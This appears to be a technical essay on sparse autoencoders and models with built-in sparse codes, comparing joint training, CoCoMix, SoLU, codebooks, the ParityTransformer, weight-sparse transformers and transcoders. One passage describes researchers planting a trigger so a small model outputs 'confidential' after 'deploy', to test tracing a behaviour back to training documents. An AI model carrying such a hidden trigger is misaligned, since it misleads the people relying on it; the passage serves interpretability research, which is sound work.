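On Lai's architecture, a better training objective for the SAEs may leave little of the reconstruction gap for joint training to remove. *proof of concept debugger for a small llm* trained end-to-end SAEs on the same configuration, a four-layer character model of Shakespeare with 64 dimensions and 216,000 parameters. With about ten active latents, each SAE raised the loss by less than 0.05 nats. Comparing regularised models with plain models that have end-to-end SAEs, both at an L0 of 10, would have been a much harder test for joint training.

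### Co-adaptation and the discarded SAEs

A reader asked Lai what the original SAEs were like and whether he had discarded them because they had evolved with the model and would seem more interpretable than they really were. Lai replied that they were "actually quite good" and that he was using them in other experiments. He had measured new SAEs to show that training had changed the model's weights.

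This answers the simplest form of the objection, because a model that merely suited its own SAE would not have helped an SAE trained from scratch. The later layers also could not have learned to tolerate SAE errors, since they never received a reconstruction during training. Lai measured cells B and D of the two-by-two design, the two with fresh SAEs. He did not publish matching figures for the original SAEs, so his results do not show how much further keeping them would reduce the gap.

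Two milder kinds of co-adaptation could remain after the refit. The model may have become easier to decompose only for the type of SAE used in its training loss, and fitting a different type, such as TopK, would show this. Its activations may also occupy fewer dimensions, and counting the occupied dimensions in both models would show that.

Lai acknowledges that the regularised model might also merge several features in one latent, though he found no sign of this when working with the latents. But such merging is easy to miss. In *proof of concept debugger for a small llm*, most of the latents in the traced circuits looked at first as if they had a single meaning, but seemed to change meaning with their strength. One latent at layer 4 usually marked the line break before a character's name when it was strongly active, and letters within the name when it was moderately active. Those SAEs were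 trained on a frozen model, so such latents can arise without joint training. A fair test would compare how often they occur with and without it.

### The lack of larger replications

Chen and colleagues cite a second report of concurrent training, Lai and Huang's web page *Gpt-2 circuits* (2024), and describe the approach as demonstrated only in toy settings. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication with a model at least as large as GPT-2 small.

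The computation and memory required are one likely reason. When a reader offered to try the method on GPT-2 small, Lai warned that it adds considerable computation and pointed to the adapters of Chen and colleagues as more practical. If GPT-2 small had an SAE with 24,576 latents at each of its 13 sites, the SAEs would contain about 490 million weights, four times as many as the model, and their encoders alone would need about twice as many multiplications per token as the model does. Mack and colleagues say that models with built-in bottlenecks have stayed small because of the memory that a learned dictionary takes up at every layer.

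The nearest experiment on a larger model is *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), which adapts Gemma-2-2B and part of an SAE together. It first finetunes a published TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, using a penalty that pushes the decoder's directions towards being perpendicular. It then freezes the decoder, inserts the SAE after layer 13 of 26, and trains low-rank adapters in the model's attention layers and in the rest of the SAE. Each stage makes one pass over a set of mathematics problems.

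In the second stage the model and the encoder learn together, but only from cross-entropy, with no term that rewards accurate reconstruction. Everything that reaches the later layers passes through the SAE, so those layers can learn to work with whatever it produces, as they did in the adapter experiments of Chen and colleagues. A low loss after such training would therefore not show that the activations had become easier to reconstruct. In his reply to the reader, Lai described the method missing here, which is to let the SAE's features and the model's weights inform each other without freezing either.

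### Learning to predict another model's latents

Continuous Concept Mixing, or CoCoMix, does bring an SAE into the pretraining of models with over a billion parameters, although it trains no SAE. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, trained new models to predict which latents matter in an existing SAE for GPT-2, the 124-million-parameter model. The method works in these steps:

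1. GPT-2 reads the training text, and its SAE gives every latent a score at each token.
2. The program multiplies each score by the gradient of GPT-2's next-token loss with respect to that latent. The product estimates the latent's influence on the prediction, and the latents with the highest values become labels.
3. The new model learns to predict these labels from its own hidden state at that token, through a linear layer.
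4. Another linear layer compresses the strongest predicted latents into one vector, which the model inserts into its sequence after the token. Later layers read both.

The training loss is the next-token loss plus a weighted loss for predicting the labels. After 20 billion tokens of training, the models' perplexity (the exponential of their cross-entropy loss, so lower is better) on web text was as follows:

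| Parameters | Ordinary training | CoCoMix | Difference in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 25.3 | 24.7 | 0.02 |
| 386 million | 16.3 | 15.9 | 0.02 |
| 1.38 billion | 14.3 | 13.9 | 0.03 |

In a longer run on 200 billion tokens, the largest CoCoMix model matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens. The saving in compute is smaller, because the inserted vectors lengthen the sequence and so increase the compute per token. But Tack and colleagues also tried inserting learned filler tokens in the same places, which takes at least as much compute, and CoCoMix did better.

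The sparse labels seem to help. When Tack and colleagues made a 69-million-parameter model predict GPT-2's whole hidden state instead, it performed worse. They suspect that the full state contains noise that the SAE leaves out. The result fits the idea that part of an activation is dispensable, though a hidden state may simply be harder to predict.

We can learn little about the reconstruction gap from these results, because the SAE comes from another model and stays fixed, and the new model only has to make certain latents predictable from its hidden state. The hidden state can also contain anything else, and all of it passes to the later layers alongside the inserted vector. No part of it has to be a sparse sum of directions, so the model can benefit from the sparse labels without giving up any dense computation. Tack and colleagues suggest learning the concepts during pretraining as future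 work, which would bring their method closer to joint training.

### A decisive experiment

The CoCoMix runs do show that an experiment of the necessary size is feasible. Models with about 70 million, 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens of text with little repetition, would largely remove the overfitting explanation and show whether the benefit grows or shrinks with scale. At each size, the experiment needs at least these training runs:

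| Training run | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Plain model, with SAEs fitted afterwards | Gives the gap that joint training has to beat |
| Plain model, with SAEs learning alongside but their gradient blocked | Shows the effect of training SAEs for longer |
| Joint training at several values of λ | Traces the trade-off between the model's own loss and the gap |
| Joint training with an autoencoder that uses the same k directions on every token | Shows how much of the gain comes from using fewer dimensions |
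| Plain model with the SAEs' share of the compute added to its own training | Shows what the joint model gives up at equal compute |

After training, every model, including the jointly trained ones, should get fresh SAEs of the same width and L0, with the short finetune that Karvonen introduced. Joint training would be of little use if it achieved no more than this finetune does. An L0 of 32 or 64 would be at most about 8% of the dimension in a model as wide as GPT-2 small. Some of the fresh SAEs should be of a different type from those in the training loss, and some should be at sites that had no SAE during training, in case the model has moved its dense computation there.

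The main measure should be the loss with a newly trained SAE inserted, reported next to the model's own loss. Inserting SAEs at all sites at once would show whether the benefit remains when their errors compound. Measuring how many dimensions the activations occupy and running tests such as SAEBench would help rule out improvements that don't make the model easier to understand.

Each run would need several random seeds. The CoCoMix models differed from ordinary ones by only 0.02 to 0.03 nats, and an increase in loss that size from sparsity would be easy to confuse with chance variation between runs. Lai could train ten pairs because his model was tiny. At 1.4 billion parameters, three seeds may be the practical limit, so the variation between runs would have to be estimated from the smaller models.

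If the jointly trained models have a lower loss than the plain ones when both run with fresh, finetuned SAEs, and no higher loss than plain models with equal compute when both run without SAEs, then much of the post-hoc gap was representation mismatch. Training can then remove it without sparsity measurably harming the model. If the gap closes only at values of λ that raise the model's own loss by a similar amount, joint training has only replaced the gap with a worse model. If the plain models do just as well once their SAEs are finetuned, most of what joint training could remove was fitting error.

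Lai suggests first finetuning GPT-2 small with the SAE terms added, which takes less compute than training it from scratch. A second copy would need the same amount of extra training without those terms, because further training alone could change the reconstruction gap. A clear improvement would justify the full experiment, but a failure would be harder to interpret, since a trained model may be unable to rearrange its activations in ways it could have learned from the start.

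## Models that compute through a sparse code

When Lai trained a model jointly with its SAEs, the later layers still received the original activation, so the model's predictions never depended on the sparse code. With a sparse bottleneck, the predictions do depend on the code, because the next layer receives only the bottleneck's output, both during and after training.

This makes the loss gap zero by construction, because a model trained with a bottleneck has no version without one to compare it with. Removing the bottleneck would give the next layer activations unlike those it was trained on, so the predictions would probably get worse.

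The bottleneck's output can still differ from its input. In the first section's example, TopK dropped latent 3, the only one that the later layers used. If that code were a bottleneck, the model's own loss on this token would be 0.69 nats, however well the code reproduced the rest of the activation. The loss would fall only if the model moved the useful information to a latent that TopK keeps. Cross-entropy rewards that change more with a bottleneck than in joint training, where the later layers can use latent 3's component directly. The change may still be hard to learn, because TopK passes gradient only through the latents it keeps, so the model has to learn from other tokens on which latent 3 scores high enough to be kept.

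Reconstruction error therefore no longer measures damage to the predictions. Any harm from computing through the sparse code appears in the model's own loss, and researchers can express it as the extra training the model needs to match a dense one.

### SoLU, codebooks and TopK hidden states

Anthropic tried a soft version of this idea in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in a transformer's MLP sublayers. If u is the vector of inputs to the neurons, their outputs are

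SoLU(u) = u ⊙ softmax(u)

where softmax turns u into positive weights that add up to one, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A neuron whose input is much larger than the others' keeps most of its value, while the rest shrink. For u = (4, 1, 1, 1) the output is about (3.48, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04). This competition encourages neurons to specialise.

According to Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* page, SoLU significantly increased the share of neurons that people could match to a concept in randomised, blinded tests, with little or no drop in performance. But the page adds that SoLU may make some features easier to understand by hiding others. *Interpretability isn't free*, a critical essay, quotes a passage in which the researchers suspect that many features not aligned with neurons are essential to the loss.

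The hiding is possible because SoLU shrinks values without setting them to zero. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a later layer normalisation can amplify the small values again. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. With four neurons, SoLU turns the input (4, 0, 0, 0) into (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and the much weaker input (0.4, 0, 0, 0) into (0.13, 0, 0, 0). Normalisation turns both into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), which removes the suppression. SoLU may have reduced performance so little because layer normalisation could undo its suppression.

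Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, used a bottleneck that lets no small values through. They replaced a layer's activation with a combination of a few vectors from a fixed-size list of code vectors. The code is discrete, so it records which vectors are present but not how strongly. In the earlier example of a code with 65,536 latents, the choice of latents carried 728 of the 1,240 bits per token, and a discrete code would pass on only those 728 bits.

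Tamkin and colleagues put the codebooks on the outputs of attention heads and MLP sublayers, before the model adds these outputs to the residual stream. They left the stream intact because deep networks train better with an uninterrupted path through the layers. Each restricted output is a sum of a few known vectors, but the stream accumulates these sums across many layers, so the input to a late layer may not be sparse. Mack and colleagues say the approach produced interpretable features and allowed successful steering in models of up to 410 million parameters, but that it does not address the drawbacks of putting a wide codebook into a narrow model.

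*TopK Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler design, which applies TopK to the model's hidden states so that the neurons serve as latents. These models performed competitively with a moderate increase in parameters to make up for the sparsity. Researchers can follow one neuron across layers and training checkpoints without matching latents from separately trained SAEs.

### The ParityTransformer's fixed dictionary

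A wide learned dictionary at every layer takes a lot of memory. In a model with 24 layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, encoders and decoders for 32,768 latents would add 3.2 billion weights to the model's own 1.3 billion. Mack and colleagues avoided this in their ParityTransformer by not learning the dictionary. They hypothesized that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will produce interpretable features if the model has to compute through it. Training therefore fits the model's activations to fixed directions, instead of fitting the directions to the activations as an SAE does.

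The program computes each latent's direction from the latent's number, written in binary. Each coordinate of the direction depends on a fixed selection of the bits. The coordinate is 1/√d if an even number of those bits are 1, and −1/√d otherwise. The model is named after this even-or-odd check, which is called parity.

For example, with four dimensions and three-bit latent numbers, the first three coordinates can each depend on one bit and the fourth on all three. A coordinate is −0.5 if its bits include an odd number of 1s and 0.5 otherwise. Latent 5 is 101 in binary, so its direction is (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Latent 6 is 110, so its direction is (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to latent 5's.

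For 2,048 dimensions, the selections fit in a table of 2,048 by 22 bits, which can generate about four million directions. Mack and colleagues took their table from the theory of error-correcting codes, at the suggestion of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. They prove that the dot product of any two directions is at most 2/√d + 1/d in size, or about 0.04 when d is 2,048.

The encoder has no learned weights either. A latent's score is the dot product of its direction with the activation, but scoring every latent would be slow, so the encoder searches through levels. In the largest dictionary that Mack and colleagues trained with, for a model with 1,024 dimensions, the search works as follows:

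1. The 1,024 latents on the top level are the individual entries of the activation, so the encoder can read their scores off directly. It keeps the 16 largest, ignoring their signs.
2. Each of these has 256 children among the 32,768 latents on the second level. The encoder scores only the children and keeps the best 32.
3. Each of those 32 has 256 children among the 131,072 latents on the third level, and the encoder keeps the best 64.

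The encoder therefore computes about 12,000 scores instead of 164,000. Smaller versions stop after the second level, with 48 active latents.

The links between parents and children are random and stay fixed during training. A latent that matches the activation well stays inactive if none of its parents is active, so the search can miss good codes. An SAE's one-pass encoder can miss them too, but here the model's weights can adapt so that related features end up where the search will find them.

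In early experiments, up to 90% of the latents stopped activating during training. Mack and colleagues solved this by standardising each latent's score, using a running average of its mean and standard deviation. The standardised scores determine which latents stay active and serve as their values in the code. The bottleneck then rescales its output to the same length as its input.

The bottlenecks sit in front of the MLP sublayers. If B is the bottleneck and we leave out normalisation, an MLP sublayer changes the residual stream x as follows:

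x becomes x + MLP(B(x))

The MLP reads only B(x), but the model adds its output to the full x, which attention also reads. A dense component of the stream can therefore pass from layer to layer through attention and influence the prediction without appearing in a code. Mack and colleagues also tried bottlenecks in front of attention, and found that the loss was similar but the latents were harder to interpret.

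### The price in training

Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers of two sizes on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They also trained dense models of the same sizes until their loss nearly matched that of the ParityTransformers.

| Model | Training tokens | Validation loss (nats) | Time per token, relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 205 million parameters | 2.13 billion | 3.135 | 1 |
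| ParityTransformer, 203 million, two levels | 20 billion | 3.158 | 1.47 |
| ParityTransformer, 203 million, three levels | 20 billion | 3.133 | 2.06 |
| Dense, 1.3 billion parameters | 3.0 billion | 2.828 | 1 |
| ParityTransformer, 1.3 billion, two levels | 20 billion | 2.808 | 1.22 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, the ParityTransformer needed 6.7 times as many tokens and took 1.22 times as long per token, or about 8 times as long in total. The same calculation gives about 14 for the small two-level model. These two results match the ends of the 8-to-14 range that Mack and colleagues give for the larger model, so the upper end may describe the smaller one.

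The ratio depends heavily on how well the dense model is trained. Another dense model with 1.3 billion parameters took 6.82 billion tokens to come within 1% of the ParityTransformer's loss, because Mack and colleagues stopped it partway through a learning-rate schedule planned for 26 billion. The sparse model needed only 2.9 times as many tokens as that one. They based their estimate on the run with 3.0 billion tokens, which is fairer because its schedule ended when training did. But they also stopped the small dense model early, so its ratio of 9.4 is probably too low. If so, the ratio falls faster with model size than the table shows, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

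We can roughly convert this penalty back into nats. Suppose more data could remove 0.9 nats of the dense model's loss at 3 billion tokens, and this reducible loss is proportional to the number of tokens to the power −0.28. Both numbers are assumptions, though typical of language models. At 20 billion tokens, 0.53 nats would remain, so the dense model's loss would be almost 0.4 nats lower than that of a sparse model trained on the same text. This gap is larger than any single-layer gap in the first section's table, but the ParityTransformer has 24 bottlenecks, and three post-hoc SAEs alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss to 3.55.

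Inserting the GPT-4 SAE at one layer had the same effect as a tenfold cut in pretraining compute. Making the inputs to every MLP sparse has a similar effect in the ParityTransformer. This comparison is biased in the ParityTransformer's favour, because the GPT-4 SAE replaced the whole residual stream, so nothing could bypass it. A better test would insert post-hoc SAEs before every MLP of the dense model, adapt them to one another, and compare the resulting loss at equal total compute. Mack and colleagues do not report such a test.

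It is also unclear how much of the nearly sevenfold increase in tokens comes from sparsity and how much from using a dictionary whose directions are fixed in advance. Mack and colleagues timed models with an ordinary TopK bottleneck and a learned dictionary at each layer. These took 3 to 16 times as long per token as dense models, and the largest ran out of memory. They report the speed of these models but not their loss. If models with a learned dictionary needed far fewer tokens, fixing the directions would account for much of the increase.

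Sparse computation does not inherently require extra compute. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights on each token, reach a given loss with less compute than dense models, and Mack and colleagues cite work in which this advantage grows with scale. These models save compute by skipping weights, but they still pass dense vectors between layers. The extra compute that the ParityTransformer needs therefore seems to come from restricting what the MLPs can read.

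### The error inside the bottleneck

Mack and colleagues do not report the bottleneck's reconstruction error. A zero loss gap does not limit this error, and it may well be large, because the code has only 48 active latents, their values are standardised scores rather than the best-fitting ones, and the output is rescaled to the input's length even when its direction is wrong. If the residual stream were unstructured noise in 2,048 dimensions, 48 latents chosen in this way would capture only about a fifth of its variance. The trained model must do better than that wherever its MLPs need the information, but training does not push it to do better elsewhere.

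The error matters because the MLP receives B(x), while attention and the final prediction still use x. The part of x missing from B(x) has no effect on that MLP, so an explanation of the MLP can leave it out, but an explanation of the whole model has to include it. The ParityTransformer therefore has an unexplained remainder, as a model with a post-hoc SAE does, though none of it enters the MLPs.

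One version, which Mack and colleagues label Aux, was trained to reduce this error. Its loss is

total loss = CE + 0.1 × (squared reconstruction error) + 0.05 × (variance term)

Like R in joint training, the reconstruction term pulls the residual stream towards values the code can express. The variance term rewards latents whose values vary widely across the tokens where they are active. In pilot experiments, the reconstruction term improved scores on automated descriptions of the latents, and the variance term improved probing scores.

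The Aux model's loss was 2.842, against 2.808 for the model trained without the extra terms. Under the rough assumptions above, closing that gap of 0.034 nats would take about 14% more training tokens. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the Aux model's accuracy was 26.4%, against 31.1%. Mack and colleagues trained only one model of each kind and added both terms at the same time, so we cannot tell how much of the difference the reconstruction term caused, or how much it reduced the error.

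Most of the interpretability tests used the Aux model, but the estimate of training compute comes from the model without the extra terms. The tested features therefore took somewhat more compute to train than estimated.

### Comparisons with post-hoc SAEs

For these tests, Mack and colleagues fitted several kinds of SAE to the dense model with a similar loss. On SAEBench, the ParityTransformer's latents did better than the SAEs at sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents can identify a known property of the text. They also showed almost no feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent already covers. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "short" because another latent represents that word. An SAE can learn this by tilting the specific latent's direction towards the general one, which a fixed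 dictionary does not allow.

The ParityTransformer's latents did worse on automated interpretation than those of both TopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size. In this test, a language model describes each latent and tries to predict when it will be active. It is the SAEBench test that comes closest to measuring whether a person could understand the latents.

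Another test examined whether editing a model's sparse code could change its answers. For the prompts "The nurse said that" and "The doctor said that", the test edited one, two or four active latents from one prompt to bring its activation closer to the other's, then checked whether the model's preferred pronoun changed. On this task and two others, the ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the SAEs. The advantage was smallest on a task that depends mainly on attention, which has no bottleneck.

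The edit count favours the ParityTransformer, because one edit can replace an active latent with a different one, while an SAE needs two edits to switch off the old latent and switch on the new. The program also writes the edited vector into the residual stream after the layer, where attention and all later layers read it. Normally, only the MLP reads the bottleneck's output, so the test bypasses the path that makes the latents native to the model. On one of the three tasks, each run had only 17 to 23 usable pairs of prompts.

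To test steering, Mack and colleagues strengthened the latents associated with a concept such as religion or war, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the resulting text for the concept and for fluency. The ParityTransformer reached a higher peak concept score than the dense model, about 0.23 against 0.18, and its fluency declined more slowly as the steering grew stronger. Mack and colleagues suggest that later bottlenecks discard the unnatural components that steering introduces. But both scores are low on a scale from 0 to 2, where 0.5 means very subtle hints. The comparison also used a different steering method for each model, chosen because it worked best for that model. The ParityTransformer received small changes at every layer, and the dense model received one change at a single layer.

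### Weight-sparse transformers and bridges

A bottleneck limits how many latents are active but not how many connections each one has. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations in most places in the model.

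They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the task loss below a target, replacing each removed part with its average activation. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the place where the string ends.

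Making the weights sparser also made activations in the residual stream sparser, as measured by kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large. This suggests that ordinary activations are dense partly because of training, rather than because language modelling requires it. Restricting the activations directly helped only up to a point, beyond which models of the same ability had larger circuits.

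Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. Part of this gap comes from current hardware rather than from the computation that sparsity requires in principle. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion of these operations per second, but only about 60 trillion of other kinds, and scattered nonzero weights cannot use the faster operations efficiently. Even so, Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. Keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights also remains a challenge.

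Since nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way, they also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond, with a bridge between them before each attention and MLP sublayer. Each bridge has an encoder f, a linear map followed by a form of TopK, which turns the dense model's activation into the sparse model's, and a linear decoder g, which does the reverse. Each bridge is therefore an SAE whose latents are the entries of the sparse model's residual stream.

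The dense model stays fixed, while the sparse model and the bridges learn together from four kinds of loss:

- the sparse model's own next-token loss;
- the normalised squared error between f(dense activation) and the sparse activation, and between g(sparse activation) and the dense one;
- the KL divergence from the dense model's predictions when the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model finishes;
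- the same divergence when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

Bridges bring the reconstruction gap back. The sparse model has no gap of its own, but it explains the dense model only as well as the bridges translate between the two. An error in a bridge is part of the dense model's computation that the sparse model does not reproduce, much like an SAE's reconstruction error. The training also covers only one switch between models per run, so it does not directly train the bridges to work over several switches in a row, which is the setting where post-hoc SAEs degrade the model most.

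Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by steering. They changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to a four-layer dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change for the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The experiments show that some features in the two models correspond, but they don't measure how much of the dense model's computation the sparse model captures.

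### Native features and understandable features

The main argument for built-in codes is that their features are the ones the model uses. The features a post-hoc SAE finds might instead reflect patterns in the text or the SAE's own design. Mack and colleagues cite evidence for this worry, including a finding that SAEs fitted to randomly initialised transformers scored almost as well on automated interpretation as SAEs fitted to trained ones. In the ParityTransformer, by contrast, an MLP cannot respond to anything outside the code.

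The argument is right about causal use, but that is a weak requirement, since every neuron in an ordinary MLP also affects what follows. Researchers turned to SAEs because they could not understand those neurons one at a time, though even that difficulty may have been overstated. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE latents. If so, a dense model's own neurons are already useful units for some purposes, without any extra training.

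A native unit can combine unrelated features, as the ParityTransformer's latents do. Each latent can be positive or negative, and Mack and colleagues found that the two signs usually stand for unrelated concepts. They therefore counted each latent as two in their tests. This makes the latents easier to interpret, but the unit in the model's code is still the single latent with both meanings.

An MLP also receives the code as a weighted sum of latents rather than as a list. This sum is a vector with as many entries as the residual stream, and the MLP's neurons can respond to any direction in that space. For example, a neuron may respond only when three particular latents are active together, which makes the combination the meaningful unit. The bottleneck guarantees that the combination consists of known latents, but each of them may have no meaning on its own.

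In one test, native latents did about as well overall as those of post-hoc SAEs at finding the documents that had taught a model a behavior. Mack and colleagues trained the small ParityTransformer to produce the word "confidential" after "deploy", then used each set of latents to search a collection of documents for the ones responsible. They fitted the SAEs to the same model's MLP inputs, with the same number of latents active. The native latents were especially good in some later layers, but precision was low for both. The native latents do have the practical advantage of not requiring an SAE to be trained for each layer.

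Weight-sparse models allow a more direct test of how much of a native structure people can understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights in the MLP sublayers of four small models. For each weight, the test works as follows:

1. The program sets the weight to zero and records which predictions change most.
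2. A language model reads those passages and writes short Python functions that are meant to identify the tokens on which the weight matters.
3. The program restores the weight only on the tokens that a function picks out. A good function recovers at least 75% of the lost performance.
4. The program then restores the weight only on the other tokens, which should recover at most 25%. The function must also pick out no more than half of all tokens.

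A description counts as reliable only if it keeps working on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Weight-sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

Sparse training made a large difference, especially between the two story models, which have the same architecture. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss had a reliable description. But most nonzero weights had none, even though all of them are part of the model's own computation. Some of these weights may have a meaning too complicated for a short function, and others may have effects too small to measure. The test also covers only when a weight matters, which is easier to determine than what it does.

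Gao and colleagues likewise found that concepts in their more complex circuits were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that a small amount of superposition may help a model even when training strongly favours sparsity, or that their models were too narrow to avoid it.

Researchers can use models with built-in codes to test SAEs because, unlike in ordinary models, the code is known. They can fit a new SAE to a model such as the ParityTransformer or the Sparse Transformer, which applies TopK inside its MLPs, and check whether the SAE finds the code that the model computes with.

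## Fitting autoencoders to models whose sparse code is known

If a layer is built so that every output is a sum of a few known vectors, any reconstruction error from an SAE of the right size comes from how the SAE was fitted.

### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a family of small language models with layers of this kind. The training text was TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each model has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and its MLP sublayers compute

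MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

Each row of V_in is the input pattern that activates one neuron, and the matching column of V_out is the vector that neuron adds to the residual stream. In the main model, the Sparse Transformer, each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and TopK keeps eight of them active on each token. The output is therefore a weighted sum of eight columns of V_out, which is the form an SAE assumes. Attention and the residual stream remain dense.

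The neurons are also fairly easy to understand, judging by automated interpretation of 100 randomly chosen ones with GPT-4o-mini. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per MLP | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Dense, similar loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |

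The dense model of the same width scored much lower, so most of the gain comes from sparsity. The SAE test does not depend on these scores, because the columns of V_out are the true dictionary whether or not a person can understand them.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons, and fitted the validation loss with

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

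where M is the number of neurons per MLP divided by 256, and K is the number of active neurons. At a fixed width, going from 64 active neurons to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, which is a rise of about 3%. To find the extra width that cancels this rise, we set the two losses equal:

M₂^(−0.038) · 8^(−0.015) = M₁^(−0.038) · 64^(−0.015)

(M₂ / M₁)^0.038 = (64 / 8)^0.015

M₂ / M₁ = 8^(0.015 / 0.038) = 8^0.395 ≈ 2.3

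The sparser model therefore needs about 2.3 times the width. The confidence intervals of the two exponents allow anything from 1.9 to 3.0.

This figure compares two sparse models, so it leaves out the larger step from dense to sparse. The dense model with a similar loss had 1,024 neurons per MLP. The Sparse Transformer needed eight times as many, which adds to the compute needed to train sparse models. Extra width also helps less once many neurons stop firing. With 16,384 neurons and eight active, 22.9% were dead, compared with 3.5% in the Sparse Transformer.

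### An SAE and a transcoder on the same layer

An SAE fitted to an MLP's output y receives y and reconstructs it. A transcoder receives the MLP's input x and predicts y from that:

ŷ = W_out · TopK(W_in · x + b₁) + b₂

Both produce a sparse code and a dictionary, but the transcoder has to imitate what the layer does to its input.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared transcoders with SAEs on the MLPs of ordinary models. On Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, transcoder latents scored 79% on a test of automated interpretation, against 70% for SAE latents. But the transcoder raised the model's loss slightly more, by 1.23% against 1.10% for the SAE. With 64 active latents the difference was larger, at 1.46% against 0.79%.

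An ordinary MLP is hard for a transcoder to imitate because many of the MLP's neurons contribute at once, while a transcoder with 32 active latents can respond to only 32 directions of its input on each token. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a linear path from input to output, which carries the part of the computation that needs no sparse code. These skip transcoders raised the loss by 0.73% and 0.59% in the same two settings, less than the SAEs did. The difference was larger on Gemma-2-2B, where the skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.53% and the SAE by 1.60%.

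The Sparse Transformer's MLP has only eight active neurons, so a plain transcoder suits it well. Korznikov and colleagues fitted an SAE and a transcoder to the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents, of which eight were active, the same numbers as in the layer. The SAE's normalised squared error was 0.038 and the transcoder's was 0.01.

They also measured feature recovery. For each neuron's true output vector, they found the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity. These similarities averaged 0.465 for the SAE's decoder and 0.709 for the transcoder's. If the true vectors pointed in random directions, 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would average about 0.24. A cosine of 0.465 corresponds to an angle of 62°, and 0.709 to one of 45°, so even the transcoder's directions were often far from the true ones.

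They repeated the comparison with three random seeds in each of five settings to check whether the ranking depended on the type of sparsity. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

| Setting | SAE error | Transcoder error | SAE match | Transcoder match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
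| TopK, 4 active | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

The transcoder did better in every setting, including those where its sparsity rule differed from the layer's. The table also shows that letting the SAE use 16 latents instead of eight reduced its error by about 30% but hardly changed its match with the true directions.

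### Why the SAE missed the true directions

The SAE would have reproduced every output exactly if its decoder had contained the columns of V_out and its encoder had picked the right eight. So the poor match does not come from a missing sparse code, too small a dictionary or too tight a limit on active latents.

The transcoder with eight active latents could have represented the whole layer exactly by copying V_in and V_out, which would have given it the same rule for choosing neurons. Its remaining error must therefore come from optimisation. The run with 16 active latents supports this. That transcoder has to activate eight latents too many, so it cannot copy the layer exactly, yet it reached a lower error than the transcoder with eight.

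It is less clear why the SAE did so much worse. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the transcoder has the harder task, because it is not given the output it has to produce. They conclude that imitating a function pushes training towards the model's real features, while an SAE can reach a low error with directions that happen to reconstruct well. But the SAE's task is harder in one respect, because it has to infer which neurons the layer chose from y, after their eight vectors have been added together. The transcoder's encoder takes the largest linear scores of x, which is also how the layer chooses its neurons.

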